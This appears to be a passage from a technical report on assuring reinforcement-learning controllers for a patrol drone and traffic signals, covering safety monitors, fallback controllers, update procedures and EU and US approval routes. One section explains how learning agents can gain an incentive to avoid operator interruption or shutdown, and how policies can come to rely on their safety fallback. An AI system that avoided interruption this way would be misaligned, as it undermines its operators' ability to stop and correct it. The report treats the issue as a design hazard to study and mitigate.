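| An estimate of conditions, such as wind, with frozen weights | Nowhere new, if tests covered every estimate | All of it, on the same condition |
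| The choice among certified controllers | Any sequence of those controllers | Proofs that hold for every sequence |
| A few gains, within bounds | Any setting inside the bounds | Tests and proofs that cover the whole range and the speed of change |
| A limited correction to a fixed controller's commands | As far as the largest correction allows | The fixed controller's results, with wider margins |
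| The whole policy | Anything the equipment permits | Evidence about the monitor, fallback and hardware |

Even small adjustments can use up a safety margin. Suppose the example drone adapts a thrust gain that the policy and the fallback controller share, and the change can weaken braking by up to 10%. The drone could then need 49.2 m to stop, just inside its 50 m trigger distance. If braking could weaken by up to 20%, the drone could need 54.4 m and cross the fence. A learned correction that can add 1 m/s to a ground speed of 15 m/s could raise the stopping distance to 50.7 m, so the designers would have to cap the uncorrected speed at 14 m/s.

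Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues made the argument behind this ranking in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (2007). Adaptation during operation is hard to assure because nobody fully knows the behaviour beforehand, so they suggest assuring its bounds instead. They also warn that a bound in the wrong place can block adaptation that could save an aircraft. For example, a damaged aircraft may need an unusual rudder position to fly straight, which a tight limit on the rudder would prevent. They therefore prefer limits on how the whole aircraft moves.

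Researchers have tried most of these kinds of adaptation, but much of the work is in simulation. Of the five aircraft studies below, only the canyon flights and the Cessna Citation tests used real aircraft.

### Choosing among certified controllers

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated quadrotor a library of 81 conventional controllers with different gains. The learned policy only picks which controller flies the drone for the next tenth of a second.

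It isn't enough for each controller to be stable by itself. Switching between two stable controllers can still make a drone unstable, because each may let one kind of error grow while it reduces another. Tsai and colleagues therefore required all 81 to shrink the same measure of total error,

$$V(z) = z^{\mathsf T} P z,$$

where $z$ lists the errors in position, speed and so on, and the matrix $P$ sets their weights. If every controller lowers $V$ whenever it nears the limit, no sequence of choices can push $V$ past it. The guarantee holds even if the policy chooses at random, as it sometimes does during training.

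The policy was frozen in the reported tests. But the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions, so in principle the policy could keep learning in service without losing this guarantee, though its performance results would go out of date.

The benefit was small. Compared with one fixed controller from the library, the policy cut the average hover error from 13.3 mm to 10.9 mm. But in a 2 m/s wind, it reached its target on time in only 82% of flights, compared with 100% for the fixed controller.

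The shared certificate seems to have mattered more. The researchers built a second library of 81 controllers, each stable alone, for which the same procedure found no shared measure. When sensor readings arrived 60 ms late, the policy stayed safe in every flight with the certified library and in 2% of flights with the second. At 100 ms, every controller failed. The proof assumes no delay, but the example drone has a total delay of 0.5 s, so its designers would need a certificate that accounts for the delay. The certificate limits only tracking errors, so a separate monitor must enforce the geofence.

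### Adding a limited correction

*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) leaves a simulated aircraft's autopilot unchanged and puts a learned supervisor above it. The supervisor can adjust the autopilot's target airspeed, altitude and heading by amounts from a short list. It can always choose to make no change, and only the autopilot moves the control surfaces.

The average path error fell from 339 m with the autopilot alone to 45 m. The improvement came mostly from the scenarios where the autopilot did worst, and airspeed errors increased. The simulation is also unlike any real small drone, since it starts a 1.56 kg airframe at 140 m/s, which the paper describes as a stress-test value. The architecture is more useful than these results because, if the learned part fails, the team can switch it off and still have an autopilot with its own test record.

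### Learning the wind in a canyon

For *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon in their laboratory. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed the drone more as they got closer together. The policy that steered the drone and a model that predicted the coming disturbances both learned during the flight.

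A safety check used those predictions to calculate where the drone could end up after each proposed command. If the drone might hit a wall or become unable to return to its current state, a conventional controller flew that step instead.

The calculation represents the possible states as a *zonotope*, a symmetrical shape made from a centre point and a list of arrows called generators. To reach any point in the shape, one starts at the centre and moves along each arrow, forwards or backwards, by up to its full length:

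$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\,c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_m g_m \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\,\}.$$

Suppose the example drone's position is uncertain by 1 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s. With position first and speed second, the generators are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. After one second, the speed error also shifts the position, so the second generator becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. Wind that can change the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² adds a third, $(0.25, 0.5)$. The position uncertainty is now the sum of the first entries, 1.75 m. Each step only multiplies the generators by a matrix and adds to the list, which is fast enough to do in flight if a linear model describes the drone well.

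Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with learned disturbance bounds and five with fixed worst-case bounds. The check approved an average of 63.1% of the policy's commands in the canyon with learned bounds and 25.0% with fixed ones.

This shows that learned bounds interfere less, which is nearly inevitable if they are narrower. It provides little evidence about safety, because the paper gives no collision rate, and even five flights without a collision would be compatible with a rate of 45%. The test was also easy. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and the drone's target moved 5 cm at a time, at intervals of at least 10 s. The policy was trained to copy the conventional controller's commands, so the flights are better evidence about the safety check than about trial-and-error learning.

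The learned bounds extend three standard deviations either side of the predicted average. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the prediction is right, 0.27% of them fall outside the bounds. At 50 control steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds along each axis. Most would do no harm, but the bounds do not cover the worst case. The researchers say the method does not natively support sudden events, such as a person pushing the drone.

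This kind of adaptation changes the *monitor*, but the containment argument for the example drone depends on the monitor staying fixed. Suppose that after a calm hour the drone's software lowers its bound on wind acceleration from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s². The calculated position uncertainty over the 5.5 s stopping time then falls from 11.3 m to 6.8 m. If a stronger gust arrives, the drone could be 4.5 m farther out than calculated, which is nearly the whole 5 m margin. The geofence monitor should therefore keep its worst-case bound, and learned bounds should set only softer limits, such as how closely the drone approaches a wall at low speed.

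### A business jet that learned from nothing

The most ambitious tests used a Cessna Citation II, a business jet, with pilots on board. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. For the first 20–25 s, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and measured the response. It used the measurements to build a simple model of the aircraft, estimated the long-run penalty for its errors, and chose commands to reduce that penalty. The controller had to follow a changing target rate of pitch or roll, with each tested separately.

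In early trials the controller learned first and then froze its parameters, while in later trials it kept learning throughout. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned, so every trial tested the same learning procedure from the same starting point.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials from 2022 and 2023, seven of which failed. Five of the failures came in the first ten trials. In two of them, the model had the aircraft's response backwards, and in one of those the controller issued inverted commands.

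The later results were much better. The controller handled pilots lowering the landing gear or extending the flaps to 15° while it was learning. It also flew acceptably, with slight oscillation, when the flaps were already at 40° when learning began. But both trials in which pilots extended the flaps to 40° *during* learning failed. An adaptive controller most needs to handle large, sudden changes like this, because damage in flight would have a similar effect.

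The tests did not cover turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities. The team also counted at least one oscillating response as a success, so the score of 29 successes in 36 is generous. Still, the trials are good evidence that a controller can learn to fly a real aircraft in under two minutes. They also show why it needs protection while it learns. In a 20 s learning phase, the example drone would cover 300 m of its 400 m patrol square, and inverted commands could send it towards the fence when it should turn away.

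### What a takeover teaches the policy

A fallback protects a learning policy, but it also changes the policy's training data. Designers have to specify what the software records when the fallback overrides a command.

| What enters the training data | What the policy tends to learn |
|---|---|
| The policy's own command and the safe outcome | Dangerous commands do no harm |
| The command that reached the rotors | What the fallback's command does, but nothing about its own mistake |
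| Nothing | Nothing about the situations where takeovers are most common |
| The policy's own command and a penalty | To avoid takeovers, perhaps too cautiously |

The first option teaches a policy to rely on its fallback. If flying toward the geofence saves time and the fallback always stops the drone, the policy learns from data in which this shortcut has no penalty. Suppose the fallback goes from taking over on one flight in 50 to one in two. If it fails once in 1,000 takeovers, the drone then leaves its geofence on one flight in 2,000, five times the example's limit, even though its patrol times may have improved.

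Hadjiloizou and colleagues had the policy skip its training step whenever the check replaced a command. Under fixed bounds, the check replaced about three-quarters of the policy's commands in the canyon, so the policy learned nothing from them.

Interventions can also mislead a controller that adjusts only a few numbers. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fixed-wing drone with a conventional controller, a safety filter and a learned rule that updates 12 bounded estimates of how the real aircraft differs from its model. Suppose the controller requests an acceleration of 5 units and the filter allows only 2. The learned rule treats the missing 3 units as a weak response from the aircraft and increases the request, so the filter has to cut more.

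Their remedy subtracts the filter's change from the expected response, so that only real differences between aircraft and model count as errors. In the simulated flight, the filter intervened at about 35 s and 65 s to keep the aircraft within its attitude limits. Without the correction, the estimates climbed until they hit their bounds, but with it, the interventions did not affect the learning. This was one simulated scenario, but the mechanism would apply to any adaptive controller behind a filter.

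### Learning to avoid interruption

A policy can also learn to avoid being stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems for learning agents, explains why. If an agent gets no reward after being switched off, it has an incentive to prevent shutdown when it expects its future reward to be positive, and to be switched off early when it expects that reward to be negative.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined the goal of a *safely interruptible* agent, which neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their formal version. The agent must eventually learn a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again, even though people interrupt it while it learns.

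Whether an algorithm achieves this can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning updates as if the best available action comes next, whereas Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, even if an operator imposed it.

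Suppose the example drone can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 6. On half of its trips along the short route, an operator sends it home, which earns nothing. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns the short route a value of 10, because continuing is still the best action there. Sarsa assigns it the average, 5, so the drone learns to take the long route and avoid the place where the operator intervenes.

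The operator may have wanted that, if the short route passes over a crowd. But Sarsa learns only where interventions happen, not why. If the operator can intervene only where the radio link is good, Sarsa also learns to favour routes where the link is poor.

Q-learning doesn't learn from interruptions, which is also a drawback. The drone will keep choosing the route that passes over the crowd, and the operator will have to keep stopping it, unless the team puts the hazard itself into the fixed limits or the reward.

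The result also requires that the operator replace the agent's action rather than freeze the agent in place. The agent must explore enough, and interruptions cannot be constant while it learns. Even then, the guarantee applies only after unlimited learning, which no fleet reaches. It also does not cover many practical controllers. Policy-gradient methods, which include Kwesiga and colleagues' signal training, are *on-policy* like Sarsa, meaning they learn from the behaviour they produce. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that they are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

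Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an ablation study of training with run-time assurance, switching parts of the design on and off to find out what each contributed. In simulated pendulum and spacecraft-docking tasks, policies trained with a safety system sometimes came to depend on it. This was more common with on-policy methods.

For the example drone, it would be sensible to log the policy's command, the command that reached the rotors and the reason for any difference. Training could then penalize the policy when the geofence fallback takes over, which depends only on physics, but not when a human overrides it. Before each release, the team should also fly the policy in simulation with the fallback switched off. If the policy leaves the geofence far more often than earlier versions, it has started to rely on the fallback. The policy should also have no command that affects the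 human override, such as a choice of radio channel.

### Neighbouring signals that learn together

Much of what a policy learns at an intersection is how the neighbouring signals behave. If those signals are also learning, the traffic patterns it trained on soon disappear.

Two signals, A and B, are 150 m apart on a street that carries 600 cars an hour in each direction. With a 60 s cycle, A releases groups of ten cars, and B needs about 23 s of green to clear each group. If A's controller switches to a 120 s cycle because that reduces delay at A, it releases 20 cars at a time. The hourly count is the same, but B now needs 43 s of green, and 20 cars fill the lane between the signals. B then lengthens its greens, which sends larger groups back towards A, so the traffic patterns are now new to both controllers.

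Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each signal responds. Suppose A lengthens its green by 10 s, and each signal then adds $k$ seconds for every extra second at the other. A's total increase is

$$10\,(1 + k^2 + k^4 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-k^2} \quad \text{if } k < 1.$$

With $k = 0.5$, the total is 13.3 s and the pair settles. With $k = 1.1$, each round trip makes the next increase 21% larger. Starting from 23 s, A reaches the example's 50 s maximum green on the second round trip, and side-street drivers at both junctions wait longer. Each policy's response is reasonable for its own traffic, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

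A city could let only every second signal learn at a time. The controllers at each learning signal's immediate neighbours would then stay fixed, although effects from farther away would remain. It is safer to train the controllers for a whole corridor in simulation, release them as a single version and test them as a unit. Limiting how much a green phase can change each week would also slow any feedback enough for engineers to notice it.

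The effects of an override can also spread between signals. If a police officer takes over signal A, signal B receives unusual traffic but has no record of an interruption, so it may learn from that traffic as if it were normal demand. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses interruptions among several learners. As a practical first step, each signal could notify its neighbours when someone overrides it, so that they can leave that period out of their training data.

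### How little evidence each version collects

Frequent updates leave little time to learn whether any one version is safe. The 100-drone fleet from the earlier testing example logs 800 hours a day, so if the operator changes the policy every week, each version flies 5,600 hours. By the $3/n$ rule for failure-free testing, a week without failures supports a claim of at most about one failure per 1,900 hours.

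| Policy changes every | Hours per version | Failure rate a clean record can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | More than one in 270 hours |
| Week | 5,600 | More than one in 1,900 hours |
| Month | 24,000 | More than one in 8,000 hours |
| Year | 292,000 | More than one in 97,000 hours |

If each drone learns separately, the fleet has 100 different policies. Each drone collects 56 hours of data on its own policy per week, which is only enough to support a claim of at most one failure per 19 hours.

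An operator could argue that older flights should count for something because successive versions are similar. Suppose each version's hours count half as much as the next version's. The weighted total never exceeds 11,200 hours, however long the fleet has flown, so the claim only improves to one failure per 3,700 hours. The discount is also a guess, because a small change in a network's parameters can cause a large change in behaviour.

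Evidence about the fallback accumulates across versions of the controller. If 100 drones each make ten flights a day and the fallback takes over on one flight in 50, there are 7,300 takeovers a year. If all succeed, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 2,400 fails, whichever versions caused the takeovers. The claim covers only the states those versions reached, so the operator still needs to stage takeovers in other states. Weekly updates are therefore defensible only if the safety case rests mainly on containment.

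### An update procedure

A team can still update a policy safely if it treats each change as a new release. This procedure would suit both examples:

1. **Propose.** Train the new version away from the machines in service and freeze it. Record its training data, its reward and the reason for the change.
2. **Replay.** Feed it logged sensor data and compare its commands with the current version's, especially before past takeovers and alarms. One intersection makes about 121,000 decisions a week. If the versions disagree on 3% of them, software can check all 3,600 or so against the limits and an engineer can review a sample.
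3. **Shadow.** Run it on live data while the current version stays in control, for long enough to include weekends and bad weather.
4. **Test for lost safety.** Compare both versions in simulation, with the fallback on and off, and reject the new one unless it passes a rule set in advance.
5. **Release to a few.** Put it on five drones, or on one isolated corridor, and apply the same rule to real operation before going further.
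6. **Roll back.** Keep the previous version on every machine, and return to it automatically if takeovers reach the limit of four in 50 flights.

The rule in steps 4 and 5 needs a margin and a confidence level. Suppose the current version needs a takeover on one flight in 50, and the team wants 95% confidence that the new version needs one on fewer than one flight in 25. The team could fly the new version 400 times and accept it if there are at most nine takeovers. A version that needed a takeover on one flight in 25 would average 16 takeovers and pass about 4% of the time.

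A new version exactly as good as the old one would average eight takeovers and fail the test more than a quarter of the time. Five drones making ten flights each per day would also need eight days to complete the 400 flights, so this step alone rules out weekly updates.

Repeated testing weakens the rule. If a team submitted a bad version every week and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be 93%. Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the takeover rate by 10%, which this test would usually miss, the final rate is 2.6 times the original. The team should therefore compare every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as the latest one, and limit the number of attempts.

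Rolling back is simpler for drones than for traffic signals, because a drone can land, load the old policy and take off again. At an intersection, the old policy has to handle different traffic from before, because queues have built up and neighbouring signals may have adjusted to the version that failed. The city should put the affected signals on conventional control until the queues clear, then restore all the signals in the corridor to versions that have run together before.

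Learning within a flight cannot go through these steps, because the policy changes long before anyone could complete a replay. The team has to test the learning rule itself instead, from many starting points and with sudden changes such as the Citation's 40° flaps. It should also erase what the drone has learned after each flight, as Konatala and colleagues did, so that every flight begins from a tested version.

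## Getting approval under current rules and standards

Neither Europe nor the US yet has an accepted method for approving an RL controller based on its training and tests alone. A drone or traffic signal that uses one can still get permission to operate if its safety case relies mainly on parts that authorities already know how to assess. The order of approvals depends on the machine and the country, and several rules were still unfinished in early December 2026.

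### The example drone in Europe

A European operator first needs an operational authorization from the national aviation authority. To apply, the operator uses SORA to find the assurance level, which was III or IV for the example drone over a suburb. At level IV, EASA normally has to verify the drone's design as well. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. Operators can already use this route, and Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* (2026) reports that EASA's June 2026 edition of the drone rules includes the current SORA.

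EASA is adding requirements for AI in stages. In November 2025 it published a draft, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the draft to RL later. The draft applies to AI that assists a person (level 1 on EASA's scale) or works with one in a team (level 2). A summary on a drone website, 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, adds that the draft excludes systems that keep learning in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

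The draft therefore doesn't cover the example drone, even with a frozen policy, because the policy was trained with RL and nobody supervises the flight. The draft also has no legal force yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation.

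### What Issue 03 adds

EASA's concept papers set out its thinking before it writes rules. The June 2026 paper, Proposed Issue 03, extends EASA's guidance to RL, level 3 automation and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). At level 3A a person can step in when the system raises an alert, and at 3B no human takes part. The example drone would be 3A if its operator responds to alerts.

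Issue 03 is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes EASA as saying that Issue 03 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the older Issue 02 from 2024, which covers only levels 1 and 2. An applicant can use Issue 03 to prepare for a discussion with EASA, but not to prove compliance.

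Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. In Issue 03, EASA suggests that a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. An EASA board would decide whether a system qualifies. An operator whose drone replaces low-altitude helicopter patrols might have a good case, but would need data on both kinds of flight, and there is little data on a new control policy.

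There still seems to be no European route to approval for a controller that keeps learning in service. EASA's announcement does not list such learning among the additions in Issue 03, and Issue 02 covers only models whose parameters stay fixed after approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA treats model updates as a possible source of problems and includes change management in the evidence an authority needs. An applicant should therefore plan to submit every retrained policy as a new version, and consult EASA before designing a drone that learns in flight.

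### ARP6983/ED-324

Regulators often rely on industry standards to detail how to show compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been working on one for machine learning since 2019, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on AI hardware, this standard is likely to become a recognized means of compliance with EASA's future rules.

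The standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, had not been published by early December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck for the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target, but the committee then had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to deal with. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

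The first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained offline by supervised learning and then frozen. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety, according to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. A policy whose failure alone could crash a drone into a crowd would probably need a level above C. An independent monitor could help, because aviation's system standards can allow a lower level for a component when another guards against its failures.

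The monitor does not address how the policy learned. An RL policy has no fixed set of labelled examples for reviewers to inspect, and the committee has left RL to Issue 2. EUROCAE's report on RL, planned for 30 June 2027, will identify gaps in the standard but not fill them, so an accepted RL standard is unlikely that year.

A developer might try to get around the limit by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the RL policy. But the "correct" answers in that training would be whatever the RL policy did, so even a perfect copy would fly into the geofence wherever the original did. Reviewers should therefore ask for the same evidence about the RL policy as they would without the copy.

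Parts of the standard should still be useful for RL. Its development process has two halves, one for designing and validating the model and the other for implementing and checking it on the real hardware. A drone team can use the second half to show that its policy gives the same commands on the flight computer as it did in the test rig. AMLAS-RL is one way to organize the evidence for the first half, although it is a research method and not an accepted standard.

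### Claims an aviation authority can accept now

The example drone's containment argument is easier to approve than the argument that relies on the policy. An authority can check the braking distance, the separate position sensors, the battery rule and the staged takeovers with methods it already uses. It can also accept a modest claim about a frozen policy, such as that takeovers happen on no more than one flight in ten, because the team can measure that on the real drone.

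A claim that the policy alone keeps the drone inside its geofence is much harder to accept. EASA's guidance calls for a measurable bound on performance with unseen data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the operating domain, including its edges. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input. The 30,000 simulated flights in the first version of the drone's safety case would therefore not be enough. An authority also has no good reason to accept a promise that future versions will be as safe as the present one.

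EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks to avoid late surprises. It suggests that authorities first ask about the system's purpose, limits, human role, data, test evidence and monitoring in service. It also suggests they ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. An operator should be able to answer this before applying, because attributing a decision to the learned policy does not identify who is responsible for it.

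### US drones and Part 108

Most small commercial drones in the US fly under the FAA's Part 107, which requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. The example drone would need a waiver of that rule. If the operator supervised several drones at once, they would also need a waiver of the limit of one aircraft per pilot. The FAA decides on waivers case by case.

Part 108 would replace many of these waivers with a standard route for flights beyond the pilot's view. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under federal review since 10 July. The FAA had already missed its deadline for the proposal, so applicants should keep a waiver plan ready.

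The proposal assumes highly automated drones that staff direct through simplified controls rather than fly by hand. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a *flight coordinator* would oversee flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. The operator of the example drone should measure how quickly a coordinator responds when several drones are in the air, because the earlier calculation allowed only four drones per person if each drone sent an alert once an hour.

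The proposal offers permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger or riskier ones. Patrols would probably count as aerial surveying, and a permit for that work would allow up to 25 active drones. The 100-drone fleet would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system.

The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets consensus standards that the FAA has accepted. Those standards would largely determine what the manufacturer has to show about a learned policy, and the main standard for machine learning excludes reinforcement learning. If the policy changed after the declaration, the drone would no longer be running the software that the manufacturer had declared.

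Under the proposed right-of-way rules, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Applicants should be careful about relying on this, because a legal right of way is weak evidence that the two aircraft will miss each other. The drone in the earlier example needed about 850 m of warning to avoid a helicopter. At that distance, a drone 1 m across looks as small as a 1 cm bead seen from 8.5 m, so the helicopter's pilot may well not see it. The drone would also lose priority near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Ryan also cites a US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

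### When a signal controller is high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

Whether the example intersection's policy fits that definition is debatable. The supplier could argue that the policy only divides up green time, while the local controller and conflict monitor keep the intersection safe. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, supports this by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property. But a failure of the policy could also block an ambulance's route or leave a driver waiting until they run the red light. The supplier's argument is fairly strong if fixed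 limits outside the policy prevent both. The city should treat the policy as high-risk if any claim in the safety case depends on the policy working well.

For a high-risk controller, three articles of the Act matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. At the intersection, the safe state should normally be the conventional plan.
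- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning, its developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its future inputs.
- **Article 43** covers *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

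Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's autonomy, so it does not necessarily require someone to watch every junction. A traffic centre that receives reliable alerts and meets its 3.5-minute limit for switching to the conventional plan could reasonably claim to comply. A centre that has only a stop button and has never timed how quickly its staff respond would have a much weaker case.

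A signal can easily create the feedback loop that Article 15 describes. Suppose 60 cars an hour use the side street, and the policy shortens that street's green at each monthly update. If 10% of the remaining drivers switch to another route every month, only about 21 cars an hour are left after ten months. The street then appears to need little green in the policy's data, although the shorter greens caused the drop in traffic. The city could detect this by also counting cars on the parallel streets and by keeping the traffic counts from before release.

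Article 43 offers a better legal route for adaptation than aviation law does. A supplier could declare that each monthly update may change the average green time by up to 2 s, within limits of 7 s and 50 s, and must pass the tests in the update procedure. Adding a new reward or replacing the cameras might fall outside that declaration. A supplier would find it hard to declare that the entire policy may change, because it must determine both the change and the resulting performance in advance. A city that substantially modifies a controller itself can take on the supplier's legal duties.

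For road traffic, the supplier assesses its own system, and no outside body has to approve it. Like anyone who writes a safety case for their own product, the supplier has an incentive to conclude that the system is safe. A city that wants a stricter check can require an independent review in its purchase contract.

### Later dates, and a different path for drones

These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as road traffic and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

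The extra time helps because the supporting standards are not finished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the European standards on human oversight and on accuracy and robustness as drafts. Until they are final, a supplier has to decide what "appropriate" robustness means for a learned controller that runs traffic signals.

The Act applies to drones mainly through aviation law, because EU legislators did not want manufacturers to go through two approval systems. It exempts AI safety components of unmanned aircraft from most of its direct duties. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Those requirements include Articles 14 and 15 but not Article 43, so EASA does not have to copy the rule on planned changes. The Act can still apply directly to a drone's other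 AI. For example, separate rules on biometric systems would apply if the surveillance drone identified people by their faces.

### US signal rules test the cabinet

US cities generally do not need federal approval to let a learned policy choose the next green, as long as the signal displays are standard. The national manual on traffic control devices sets rules for what road users see, including the lights and their order. A city that wants to try a new kind of display needs permission to experiment.

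Equipment standards and state specifications cover the hardware. The industry standard NEMA TS 2 requires a traffic signal controller to keep working from −34 °C to 74 °C and to pass tests of vibration and electrical disturbance. States add their own requirements, such as Caltrans's rules for red flashing and Ohio's for detecting faulty sensors, and many keep lists of approved products. These tests are good evidence that the bottom layers of the intersection will work.

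Cabinet tests provide almost no assurance about the learned policy that runs a traffic signal. A supplier could replace the policy every night without repeating any of them. The city's traffic engineer may be the only person who has to judge the policy, and probably has no experience with reinforcement learning. The engineer can still use the contract to require a limit on every vehicle's wait, requests that expire, a tested return to conventional control, complete logs, and notice before each update. The engineer could also ask in the contract for results on the longest waits and near misses, which the FuzzyLight trial left out.

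### Whether rules should wait for better methods

People who want regulators to wait have good reasons. Nobody can yet prove that a large RL policy is safe throughout its operating domain. People under a drone's route have not agreed to be part of an experiment, and an operator may resist giving up a permission once its business depends on it. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly argue that excluding online learning and the most critical functions from the first issue of their standard guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

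But waiting also has drawbacks. Researchers cannot properly measure takeover rates, detector faults or drivers' reactions without putting controllers into service. Waiting does not keep learned controllers off the road either, since cities in China and the US already run AI-controlled signals. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's recent changes to the AI Act were more cosmetic than real and mainly postponed deadlines. She objects to the Act's heavy demands on high-risk systems, but even if those demands are reasonable, a later deadline helps only if somebody uses the time to develop better methods.

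EASA seems open to limited trials. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The AI Act also allows real-world tests of some high-risk systems, including those for road traffic, for up to six months, extendable once by up to another six. Six months at one intersection is about 4,400 hours, so a trial without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure per 1,500 hours. That is enough time to find common faults but far too little to show an effect on crashes. The Act also requires informed consent from test participants, and it is unclear how that would work for drivers passing through an intersection.

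Bounded trials are the better choice where other equipment limits the harm even if the policy is useless. The example intersection meets that condition fairly well, because fixed logic controls the clearance times and the maximum wait. The drone needs more care, because if its policy needed a takeover on every flight, a trial of 1,000 flights would produce about one exit from the geofence. That is acceptable over empty farmland but hard to defend over a suburb. Learning in flight over people should wait, because even a perfect geofence does not stop a drone from falling on someone inside it.

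A trial should also have a fixed end date, published results and rules for stopping early. Without them, it is just an unapproved service.

### Routes for the two examples

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The US drone routes assume that the final Part 108 rule resembles the proposal.

| Example | Route in Europe | Route in the US | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, frozen policy | SORA and an operational authorization, plus EASA design verification at level IV | Part 107 waivers now; a Part 108 permit or certificate later | An accepted standard for policies trained by RL |
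| Drone, adapting policy | The same route for each version retrained on the ground; none for learning in flight | The same route for each frozen version; no standard route for learning in flight | An accepted way to assure the learning process itself |
| Intersection, frozen policy | The city's own acceptance now; from December 2027, the supplier's conformity assessment if the policy is high-risk | Approved cabinet and controller, then the city engineer's decision | Finished standards in Europe; any required test of the policy in the US |
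| Intersection, adapting policy | As for the frozen policy, with planned changes in the technical documentation | As for the frozen policy, with update rules only if the contract includes them | An accepted test that each update, and its effect on neighbouring signals, stays within the declared limits |
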